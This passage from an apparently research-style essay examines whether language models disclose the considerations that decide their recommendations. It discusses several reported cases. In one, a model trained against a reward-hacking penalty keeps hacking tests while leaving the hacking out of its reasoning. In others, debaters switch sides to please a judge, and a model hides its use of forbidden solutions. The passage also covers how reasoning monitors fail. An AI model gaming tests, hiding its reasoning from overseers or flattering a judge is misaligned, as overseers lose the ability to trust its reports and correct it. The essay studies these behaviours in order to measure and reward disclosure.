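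Written reasoning may also be getting less informative in the newest models. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety document for Astra, a model it released in 2026, as reporting that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. This is a measure of monitorability, or how well an overseer can identify what a model is doing. Monitorability overlaps with faithfulness, but a model whose written reasoning is true but incomplete can still be hard to monitor.

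### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a case where training appears to have taught a model to stop mentioning what it was doing. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any production model.

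| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features associated with hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, matching the rise in suspicious features. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

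Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that set the reward could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although this comparison rests on only two runs.

The case is closely relevant evidence for the concern about cruxes because the reward depended on what the model wrote about its reasons, and training changed the writing more than the behavior. The supplier memos would change in the same way if memos that mentioned the delivery date kept scoring badly.

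The experiment penalized signs of misconduct directly, and its reward did not depend on what any listener believed, so it still did not test persuasion. A persuasion objective would usually score only the message that the listener reads. The crux would then probably disappear from the message first, and might remain in the private reasoning, where a developer could find it. It might not stay there, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If private reasoning that focuses on the unconfirmed date tends to lead to candid memos, and candid memos score badly, training will make that reasoning less common too.

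Accidental penalties don't always have such a large effect. OpenAI also discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning by mistake, but it investigated and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the investigation mostly reassuring, and its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A weaker or less direct penalty may do less, but nobody has published a controlled test that varies the penalty's strength.

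### Debaters who argue against their own view

An audience can also influence which position a model defends. Carro and colleagues measured what four models believed, then described to each a judge whose outlook conflicted with its belief and asked which side it would prefer to argue. One model, for example, had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would favour, but they rarely switched when the researchers did not describe the judge.

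This works like a planted-hint test, with the description of the judge as the hint. If removing the description would change which side a model picks, the judge's outlook is a crux for that choice. Carro and colleagues did not check whether the debaters disclosed this influence in their speeches, and a debater would have little reason to tell a judge that it had picked its side to please them. A listener who knew that the debater had chosen its side freely might wrongly infer that the debater believed in it.

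Expecting an opponent did not reliably keep models from switching sides. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when nobody would answer them, but o3 and GPT-4o switched more often before a debate. The researchers did not train the models themselves, so the models already had this tendency.

In the debates, the judge was another model, told to be objective and given no assigned personality. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, rewarding a model based on the judge's verdicts would give it some incentive to argue for what it believes when it can choose its side.

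The judge's own opinions are another possible explanation. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, regardless of who was arguing. If the judge already shared the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would win more often when arguing for the side they believed, even if they argued equally well for both. The researchers did not measure what the judge believed beforehand.

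Ratings of individual arguments pointed the other way. The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments, each pair written by one model on one question, with one argument for the side that model believed and one against it. Without being told which was which, GPT-5-chat consistently rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from research on people, that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, but they doubt that it carries over to AI. Another possible explanation is that the side a model rejects is often harder to defend and needs more support.

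Rewarding a model based on this judge's verdicts would favour sincere arguments, while rewarding it based on this rater's scores would favour insincere ones. Neither reward would require the model to give the reasons its belief depends on.

### Persuading without following the argument

A model might also persuade people without being able to tell which of its reasons matter. For *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and a model. Some people argued with ordinary ChatGPT, and others with a model that followed formal rules about when to assert, question, challenge or withdraw a claim. Eleven percent of those who faced the model with rules said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% of those who faced ChatGPT. These percentages depend on very few people, since one group had 28 debates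 and the other had ten.

Four other models then read the transcripts and judged, for each argument, whether the speaker gave reasons for the thesis, whether those reasons were relevant, and whether they made the conclusion more likely. Five professional annotators had answered the same questions and agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6. De Wynter and Yuan call this near chance, which understates GPT-4o's agreement, since it reached 0.6 on two of the questions. But all four models too often said a speaker had given no reasons when the annotators had found some.

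The models' verdicts also matched their own scores poorly. On average, a model chose the side whose arguments it had rated higher only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators. Many of the models' verdicts therefore depended on something other than the arguments they rated highly.

If a model cannot tell whether a reason supports a thesis, it will struggle to say which reason the thesis depends on. The evidence for this is indirect, because the models that labelled the debates had not argued them, and labelling someone else's argument is a different task from knowing what one's own conclusion rests on. Newer models may also do better.

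### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the purchasing model's memo omits the delivery date, although changing the date in the file would reverse its recommendation. There are at least three explanations:

- Concealment. The model could identify the date as decisive, but leaves it out because candid memos score worse.
- Lack of self-knowledge. The date decides the recommendation, but the model cannot report this and sincerely cites price.
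- Reasoning that never determined the answer. The model settled on Alder before it wrote out its reasoning, or by a process the text doesn't reflect, and the reasoning only makes a case for that choice.

Reasoning written after the answer was settled can be sincere or insincere, so more than one of these can be true. A model can also conceal its reasons without planning to. Shi and colleagues distinguish misleading output that is a side effect of training from output that a model selects because misleading someone serves its goal. In their example, a model might make the same false claim, that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it, because it lacks accurate information, because it has learned to agree with users, or because it is trying to keep the user engaged.

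An experimenter therefore has to do more than read the memo. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three tests.

| Test | Concealment | Lack of self-knowledge | Reasoning that never determined the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the model for correctly naming what would reverse its recommendation | It names the date | It names something else | Either result is possible |
| Read its private reasoning | The date often appears as the deciding factor | The date is missing or seems minor | The text is a poor guide either way |
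| Change the date in the private reasoning but not in the file | The recommendation usually changes | The recommendation may change | The recommendation stays the same |

The first test has to reward accuracy, because otherwise the model could name whatever the experimenter seemed to want. If the model then names the date, it was able to disclose it all along. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, since the model might be hiding its crux from the experimenter too. But models are often poor at predicting their own cruxes even when they have no obvious reason to hide them, so it is plausible that in many cases the model doesn't know its crux.

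Private reasoning can provide strong evidence of concealment, as when the Old Bailey prosecutor wrote that it should make no false claims and then made one up. Finding no such evidence means less, because a model that could control its written reasoning could keep the date out of that too. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported that the leading reasoning models had little of this control. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have very strong control, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control.

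Experiments that edit the reasoning have given mixed results. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted flaws into worked solutions to mathematics problems and asked 13 models to finish them. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy when the flaws were arithmetic errors, so the written steps clearly affected their answers. Larger models lost much less. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models mostly reach the right answer despite such edits.

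A model may give the same answer after an edit because it ignored the text, in which case the text did not determine the answer, or because it read the text, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The same study of reasoning models found that edits significantly affected how efficiently the models reasoned, which suggests that they do not simply ignore the edits. To tell which happened in the supplier case, the experimenter could look for a sentence that corrects the altered date.

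The experimenter could also forbid written reasoning. If the model recommends Alder just as reliably without it, the reasoning was probably not needed, although it might still have influenced the answer when it was there. Models are becoming more likely to manage without written reasoning as they improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better before fine-tuning can also do more afterwards without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's November study reached a similar conclusion, and found that some architectural changes have the same effect.

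The drop in incriminating information in Astra's reasoning could mean that Astra is better at keeping things out of its written reasoning, or that it needs to write less down. Asking it to avoid a particular topic in its reasoning would test the first explanation, and giving it hard problems with no room to write out its reasoning would test the second.

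## Measuring whether a model has named its cruxes

A planted-hint test checks only for the influence the experimenter planted. To find every crux missing from a memo, someone must work out what the recommendation depends on and compare that with what the memo states. Two studies from autumn 2026 supply parts of such a test. One finds questions on which a model's own forecasts disagree, and the other measures how much the answer to a question moves a prediction market.

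### Questions on which rollouts disagree

Reber and colleagues define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. Nobody can therefore find all of a model's cruxes by reading one rollout. Suppose a model forecasts 30 times whether Frontier Airlines will go bankrupt. If the forecasts differ over how much a rival airline's recent bankruptcy matters, that question is a crux, but Frontier's cash is not a crux if every forecast makes the same assumption about it.

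The researchers compared three ways of finding cruxes:

- Prediction in advance. A model names the questions on which it expects the rollouts to disagree, before it has seen any of them.
- One rollout. A model reads a single finished forecast and lists the facts that the forecast relies on.
- Many rollouts. A model reads two forecasts at a time and lists the factual questions on which they take different sides. It repeats this for every pair, even when both forecasts reach the same conclusion, because one may back a team for its careful passing and the other may expect careless passing but good rebounding.

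Comparing many rollouts takes the most work, since nine forecasts make 36 pairs and 30 make 435. Reber and colleagues used the results of this method as the reference list and tested how well the methods that take less work reproduced it.

The researchers used 59 games from the 2026 American college basketball tournament and 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the forecasts predate the events. For basketball, the small model GPT-5.4 nano wrote nine forecasts of each game from scouting reports that the researchers had collected beforehand. For Metaculus, another small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote about 30 forecasts of each event and ran new web searches for each one.

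#### Paraphrases and the shuffled baseline

Two lists of cruxes can match in substance but differ in wording. For example, asking whether world oil demand will peak within a decade amounts to asking whether it will have stopped rising by the end of that decade. To match cruxes by substance, the researchers pooled 25 predicted cruxes with 25 from the reference list for each game or event. A model then scored each pair on whether settling one crux would necessarily settle the other, and a clustering procedure grouped the cruxes that scored as equivalent. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

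The overlap means little by itself, because a crux that resembles no other forms a group of one, which can never contain both lists. To allow for this, the researchers kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels that recorded which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, the chance that a group of *c* cruxes ends up with both labels is

$$1 - \frac{2\binom{25}{c}}{\binom{50}{c}}$$

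This is zero for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 95% for a group of five. The baseline is the average over all the groups.

| Source of the cruxes | Basketball overlap | Basketball baseline | Metaculus overlap | Metaculus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| One rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes scored below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. The baseline comes from a random shuffle that mixes the two lists thoroughly, so it is roughly what two samples from one list would score. A score well below it means that the two lists cover different things. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, for example, the model predicted a disagreement over whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed over details such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in a game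 on 7 March.

For the one-rollout comparison, the researchers first removed from the reference list any crux that came from the chosen rollout. On Metaculus, cruxes from one rollout did about as well as a random sample of the reference list. In basketball, they did somewhat worse and covered only 28.6% of the reference cruxes, compared with 37.8% for a shuffle. Someone who reads one rollout carefully could therefore learn some of what the model's other rollouts would disagree about, but would miss most of it.

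#### How much the comparison shows

Part of the mismatch comes from vagueness. Only 32% of the predicted basketball cruxes stated a specific value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 91% of those in the reference list. When the researchers asked for specific cruxes, 97% stated a value and the shortfall from the baseline shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points. But it shrank only because the baseline fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%.

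Three open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, also fell short of their baselines. In a further experiment, models were at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's. This suggests that asking a model about its own cruxes gives little advantage over asking a different model. The evidence comes mostly from small models, and from forecasts of single events. A plan or a piece of software has no yes-or-no outcome to compare across rollouts.

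The two sets of questions also have different weaknesses. On Metaculus, the model that predicted the cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasters could search the web, so it could hardly have predicted that they would find a statistic rating Frontier as close to bankruptcy. In basketball, the predictor was given every scouting report, but each forecast used only one report per team. The reports sometimes contradicted each other, even about Iowa State's season record, so some of the disagreements may reflect which reports a forecast used rather than how the model reasoned.

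The matching step is also hard to verify. The researchers compared it with another model's labels for 2,000 pairs of cruxes, but that model labeled only 34 pairs equivalent, and only three of those paired a predicted crux with a reference one. The overlap depends on matches of this kind, and three are too few to estimate how accurately the procedure makes them.

The most serious limitation for a test of disclosure is that every crux counts equally, so a model that named the one decisive question and missed twenty trivial ones would score badly. Nobody changed the answer to a crux and reran the forecast to see whether the conclusion changed. The reference list is also incomplete, since the number of distinct basketball cruxes grew from 4 with two rollouts to 28 with nine and showed no sign of levelling off.

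### How much an answer would teach

Value of information offers a way to weight cruxes. Let *p* be the current probability of some outcome, and *q* the probability that the answer to a crux turns out to be yes. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the outcome after a yes, and *p*₀ the probability after a no. The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

$$H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

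Entropy is one bit when the probability is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The value of information is the expected fall in entropy:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = H(p) - \left[q\,H(p_1) + (1-q)\,H(p_0)\right]$$

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.4, and the answer to a crux question is equally likely to be yes, which would raise the probability to 0.6, or no, which would lower it to 0.2. The starting entropy is 0.971 bits. A yes would leave it at 0.971, because 0.6 is as far from certainty as 0.4, and a no would reduce it to 0.722. The average is 0.846, so the crux is worth about 0.12 bits, the expected drop in entropy.

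The formula accounts for how likely each answer is, which a test that only reverses a fact ignores. For example, Alder might have a 90% chance of being the right supplier if it delivers on time and a 10% chance if it delivers late. If the chance of late delivery is 40%, learning whether Alder will be late is worth 0.51 bits. If the chance is only 2%, it is worth 0.05 bits. The choice depends equally on the delivery date in both cases, but the manager has much less reason to investigate the date in the second.

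#### Ranking cruxes in a dispute about AI risk

Decision theorists developed the measure in the 1960s. The Forecasting Research Institute, where three of the six researchers behind CruxBench work, applied it to a dispute about AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of that study, which ran for eight weeks in 2023 and brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. During the study, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

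Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about the catastrophe if it did or didn't happen. The formula needs no other numbers. It gives a question a value of zero if the forecast would stay the same whichever way the question resolved. The participants' forecasts for each crux are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a package of code and data for reproducing the analysis.

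Even the good questions provided little information. At least half the worried participants had a question about as informative as the one in this example. Someone gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and an event a 20% chance, and would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. By the formula, the question of whether the event will happen provides 0.042 bits, or about 5% of the 0.81 bits that certainty about the catastrophe would provide. The equivalent question for a sceptic who starts at 1% provides only 0.0075 bits, but that is 9% of what certainty would provide for the sceptic. Scores in bits are therefore hard to compare between people who start with very different levels of uncertainty.

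The institute used a separate measure to rank questions by how much their answers would bring the two groups together. One of the best was whether a group that tests AI systems would find by 2030 that these systems had certain autonomous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This supports the critic who thought that people who disagree rarely share a crux, although it covers only one unusually hard question and answers due by 2030. Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their peers would change their minds, so beliefs may depend partly on other people's opinions.

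Ranking questions this way works only if the list includes the right ones. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong post that discusses the institute's study, points out that people who disagree often see the world differently. Two people may divide a problem into different parts, so neither's crux appears on the other's list. An experimenter who lists candidate cruxes for a model may likewise leave out the model's actual crux.

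#### CruxBench

Dai and colleagues replaced the experts' estimates with market prices for 293 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract's price reflects traders' estimate of an event's probability. Eight models each received up to ten news articles about a question and proposed one crux that should resolve within a window of up to 30 days. A separate model searched the news to decide whether and when the crux had resolved. The researchers used the average price over the 24 hours before the crux resolved as the prior belief, and the average over the next 24 hours as the new one.

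Prices show only what happened. If police arrest a suspect, the market never reveals what traders would have believed without an arrest, so nobody can calculate the value of information for that one crux. Dai and colleagues instead score each change from *p* to a new probability *p′* by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL} = p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

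In the earlier example, a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.117 and a fall to 0.2 scores 0.132. Their average is 0.1245, which equals the value of information. The average score equals the value of information whenever the expected new probability equals the old one, and the researchers checked that their prices came close to meeting this condition. They could have scored the change in entropy instead, which is also right on average, but it would have given the rise from 0.4 to 0.6 a score of zero.

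The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. A crux that resolved at a random moment in the window would have averaged 0.007 bits, and one that resolved at the best moment, chosen with hindsight, would have averaged 0.129 bits. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, but the other five models did not reliably beat it. Hindsight is an unfair standard because the largest price movement may come from an event that nobody could have foreseen.

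The eight models' scores correlated strongly (0.90) with an index of general ability that combines more than 50 benchmarks, but the scores are close together and uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.009 to 0.023, which includes the scores of all the other models. Each model's training data or release also had to predate September 2025, so that the model could not already know the answers. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

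Three other models forecast more accurately when the researchers told them how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had resolved, with their average squared error falling from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, though they scored similarly. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market's price without being strong evidence about the final outcome.

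The wording of a crux also affects its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, the models proposed cruxes for the question of whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 when they arrested two. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted, so that crux scored 0.002.

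Conversely, two cruxes that resolve at the same moment get the same score regardless of their content. For a question about whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, one model's crux was whether the group and its label would announce formal talks about resuming. Another model's crux was only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. Both scored 0.50 because the same announcement settled them. Averaging scores over hundreds of questions can show that one model tends to find better cruxes than another, but an individual score is poor evidence of how good a crux is.

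### What both measures miss

Neither measure tests disclosure directly. Reber and colleagues look for something close to belief cruxes, while CruxBench tests for something close to truth cruxes. A model could therefore score highly on CruxBench by asking about investment in data centres, a good truth crux, while hiding the belief crux behind its own forecast of a recession.

Comparing rollouts can also miss the most important belief crux. In the supplier case, the file given to the model in every rollout says that Alder expects to deliver on 3 March. Changing the date to 24 March reverses the recommendation, but no rollout contains any disagreement about the date, so comparing them won't reveal this crux, however many the experimenter samples. Reber and colleagues exclude such considerations by definition, which makes sense for finding where a model's answers are unstable, but a test of hidden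 cruxes has to include them.

Editing the file would reveal the date, but not a truth crux that neither the file nor any rollout mentions, such as whether Alder's component warps in the heat. A model that leaves out such a crux has not hidden a belief crux, since its recommendation never depended on it.

### Choosing a measure of influence

An experimenter who edits a file must still decide what counts as influence. Researchers have proposed many measures of whether an explanation is faithful, and these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight of them and find that they differ in three choices:

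- what the explanation claims about the model
- which altered inputs are relevant to that claim
- how to combine the results into one score

They argue that no single measure is correct for every purpose, so anyone who uses one has to justify these choices for the case at hand.

The choice of claim matters a great deal for cruxes. One common measure removes the reasons given in an explanation and checks whether the answer loses support, while another keeps only those reasons and checks whether the answer still has support. In a hypothetical case, a model recommends Alder 90% of the time from the full file. This falls to 12% if the delivery date is replaced with a late one, and to 84% if the price is replaced with a higher one. The model recommends Alder 30% of the time when everything except the date is made neutral, and 50% of the time when everything except the price is made neutral. An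 explanation that cites the date therefore scores better than one that cites the price on the first measure, but worse on the second.

Both results make sense, because prompt delivery gives little reason to prefer Alder if Birch is also prompt, but late delivery rules Alder out. The removal measure is the right one for a crux, because a crux is something that would change the conclusion if it were reversed.

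The altered inputs need the same care. Moving the delivery from 3 March to 5 March would change nothing, because production doesn't start until 10 March, while moving it to the following year would change almost any recommendation. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a legal version of this problem. American lenders that refuse credit must tell applicants the principal reasons, and official guidance forbids them to leave any out. The guidance allows lenders to find these reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified. Shanklin and colleagues favour comparisons close to the boundary, because they show the applicant where the application fell short. For the supplier, that suggests testing a realistic delay that would push the delivery past the start of production.

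Their credit example also shows how a ranking can hide a crux. A short credit history combined with heavy use of existing credit adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. A method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits the joint effect equally, giving each of the first two factors 2 points. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the credit history alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

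Changing one factor at a time solves that problem but fails in the reverse case, where either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Removing either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Changing factors in pairs as well as singly fixes this.

### A disclosure test

An experimenter can combine these parts into a test that compares what a memo states with what its recommendation depends on. The experimenter first lists candidate considerations, some from the file and others from disagreements between rollouts, then changes each one to a realistic alternative, keeps everything else the same, and samples many new rollouts. If the file doesn't cover a question, such as whether the component holds its shape in heat, the experimenter can add a sentence that answers it one way and then the other. A consideration counts as a crux if reversing it shifts the recommendation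 by more than a threshold set in advance.

Separately, readers who don't know these results record which considerations the memo presents as decisive. A fact the memo merely mentions doesn't count. The following invented results use 100 rollouts per version of the file and a threshold of 30 percentage points.

| Change to the file | Rollouts that recommend Alder | Fall | Decisive according to the memo |
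|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | | |
| Delivery moves from 3 March to 24 March | 12 | 78 | No |
| Two-year warranty becomes none | 45 | 45 | Yes |
| Spare parts in stock become a six-week wait | 52 | 38 | No |
| Price advantage of 6% disappears | 84 | 6 | Yes |
| Good reputation becomes unknown | 88 | 2 | No |

Delivery, the warranty and spare parts pass the threshold. Of these three cruxes, the memo names only the warranty, so its omission rate is 67%. It also presents the price as decisive, but the price fails the test, so one of the memo's two stated cruxes is false, a rate of 50%. The fall from 90 to 84 when the price changes could easily be chance. Running the unedited file twice would show how much the counts vary without any edits.

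Counting omitted cruxes treats them all as equally important, so an experimenter can weight each one by its influence. The three falls add up to 161 points, and the cruxes that the memo leaves out account for 116 of them, or 72%. An experimenter who cared more about what the manager should investigate could instead weight each crux by its value of information, which requires estimating how likely each reversal is. A warranty that Alder has already signed might then count for almost nothing because it is unlikely to be reversed, even though the recommendation depends on it.

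Keeping the two error rates separate prevents a model from doing well by saying too much or too little. If the file contained 20 considerations and three were cruxes, a memo that called all 20 decisive would omit no cruxes, but 85% of its stated cruxes would be false. A memo that named only the delivery date would contain no false cruxes but would omit two thirds of the real ones. Repeating one crux in several wordings should not improve either score, so the scores should count groups of equivalent cruxes instead of sentences. Reber and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 12 basketball games, where nearly all the predicted cruxes fell into one to three groups that also contained reference cruxes. Most predictions had a match, but together they covered unusually little of the reference list.

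It is hard to decide whether a memo has named a crux, because similar sentences can differ in the detail that matters. "Delivery matters" and "Alder must deliver before production starts" are both about delivery, but a manager can learn what to check only from the second. Dai and colleagues found that when two cruxes had very similar wording and both included a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. Scorers should therefore ask whether a reader could use the memo to recognise the change that would reverse the recommendation.

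An edit can contradict the rest of the file. If the contract still gives 3 March, for example, the model may respond to the contradiction instead of the new date. Testing pairs of changes also takes many rollouts. A file with 20 considerations has 190 pairs, so at 100 rollouts per pair, a single recommendation would take 19,000. An experimenter could start with the considerations that seem most likely to substitute for one another, at the risk of missing an unexpected pair.

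### Testing a model before and after persuasion training

None of the persuasion experiments described earlier included a test like this. Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey game could include one, because its evidence lists are fixed and easy to edit. But the prosecutor can't choose its side, so the experimenter would first have to ask the model for its own verdict, then find which evidence changes that verdict and check whether it appears in the speeches. A simpler design would let the model choose which side to argue.

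The experimenter would need to repeat the edits after training instead of reusing the original list of cruxes. A persuasion objective might teach the model to recommend whichever supplier is easier to defend, and the recommendation might then depend on price. The same memo citing price would have contained a false crux before training and a true one afterwards. Comparing rollouts would also be misleading if training made the model's answers more uniform. The rollouts would disagree about fewer questions, so the model would seem to have fewer cruxes even if its conclusions still depended on the same facts.

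To measure how much of any change came from rewarding persuasion, researchers could train a second copy of the model for equally long on a reward for correct recommendations. Suppose omissions rose from 40% to 65% in the persuasion-trained copy and from 40% to 50% in the other. The persuasion objective would then account for about 15 points of the increase, and training in general for the rest.

The omission rate alone can't show whether a copy is hiding its cruxes or doesn't know them, so the experimenter could also reward each copy for correctly predicting which edits would reverse its recommendation, as in the test described earlier. If the persuasion-trained copy predicted the edits as well as before but left more cruxes out of its memos, training would have made it less candid. If its predictions also got worse, it may have become less aware of its own cruxes.

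## Rewarding models for disclosing their cruxes

A developer who can measure whether a model discloses its cruxes in a memo can also reward the model for disclosing them. A model that admits Alder has not confirmed its delivery date would then regain some of the reward it loses by writing a less persuasive memo. Nobody appears to have trained a model to disclose its cruxes, but several groups have trained models to give more accurate accounts of their own answers. Their results suggest how a reward for disclosure might work and how a model could exploit it.

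Earlier work trained models to write arguments that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained small "verifier" models to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people working under time limits got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training against a weak checker can therefore make an honest model's solutions easier for people to check too. But it doesn't make a model disclose its cruxes, because a solution that is easy to follow may not show how the model reached its answer.

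Four other methods come closer. The table shows how each would apply to the model that recommends Alder.

| Method | What the scorer receives | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons checked by experiment | The memo, and the model's recommendations from edited files | Calling the delivery date decisive, if editing it reverses the recommendation |
| Separate report | A report that the model writes after the memo | An accurate report, whatever the memo said |
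| Predictive explanation | The memo, and a reader's guess at what the model would recommend from a changed file | A correct guess |
| Crux-naming debate | The crux each side names, and the result of the opponent's test | Naming a crux that passes, and leaving none for the opponent to find |

### Reasons checked by experiment

Ordinary rewards can encourage a model to leave out its real reasons even when it isn't trying to persuade anyone. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small Llama model mathematics problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, with instructions not to use them. A reward model, which imitates human preferences, gave lower scores to responses that admitted using the book but could not detect unmentioned use. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the share of responses that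 admitted using the book from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of the improvement came from picking better solutions, but the model was still 15 points more accurate than it had been without the book's solutions.

As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues ran the model again with the solution replaced by an unrelated one. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that the model had used the book, before the reward model scored it. In a second task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes about occupations. Ordinary training with one reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations on this task from 13.7% to 20.8%. With the added admissions, the share was 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on the rule for adding them. The benefit was smaller in mathematics, where one rule lowered the share from 27.2% to 23.6% and the other left it slightly higher,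 at 28.3%.

This method removes the advantage of hiding a forbidden influence, but it doesn't reward a model for disclosing a legitimate one, such as delivery in the purchasing model's decision. Rewarding disclosure would require comparing the memo with the result of the experiment and rewarding the model when they match.

Somebody also has to think of the right edits. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this with an investigator model that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When it chose *Phineas and Ferb*, its reasoning cited the show's popularity but not its position in the list. That position was a crux, because the model chose the show in all 30 attempts when it came first and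 in only 4 of 30 when it came last.

The researchers then trained models on thousands of these findings, by imitation instead of reward. Some copies learned to explain their behaviour in full, and others learned to say whether a particular edit would change it. One test used moral disputes in which the user had offered an opinion. The copy of Qwen3-8B that wrote explanations attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. For the copy that answered yes-or-no questions, the figures were 82% and 9%, respectively. This small model could learn to recognise a crux that somebody else suggested, but not to name one reliably without prompting. In a much larger Qwen model, by contrast, the explanations cited the opinion as a cause in 61% and 31% of cases, while the yes-or-no answers rarely did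 so even when the opinion had mattered.

A model that called every consideration a crux would earn the full reward for disclosure unless the developer also penalised false cruxes. False cruxes can also do harm. The trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of new edits, but they made strong models' predictions worse because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

### A separate report after the answer

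A model might be more candid if candour could not lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers the user as usual and is then asked, in a further message, for a report on that answer, called a confession. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

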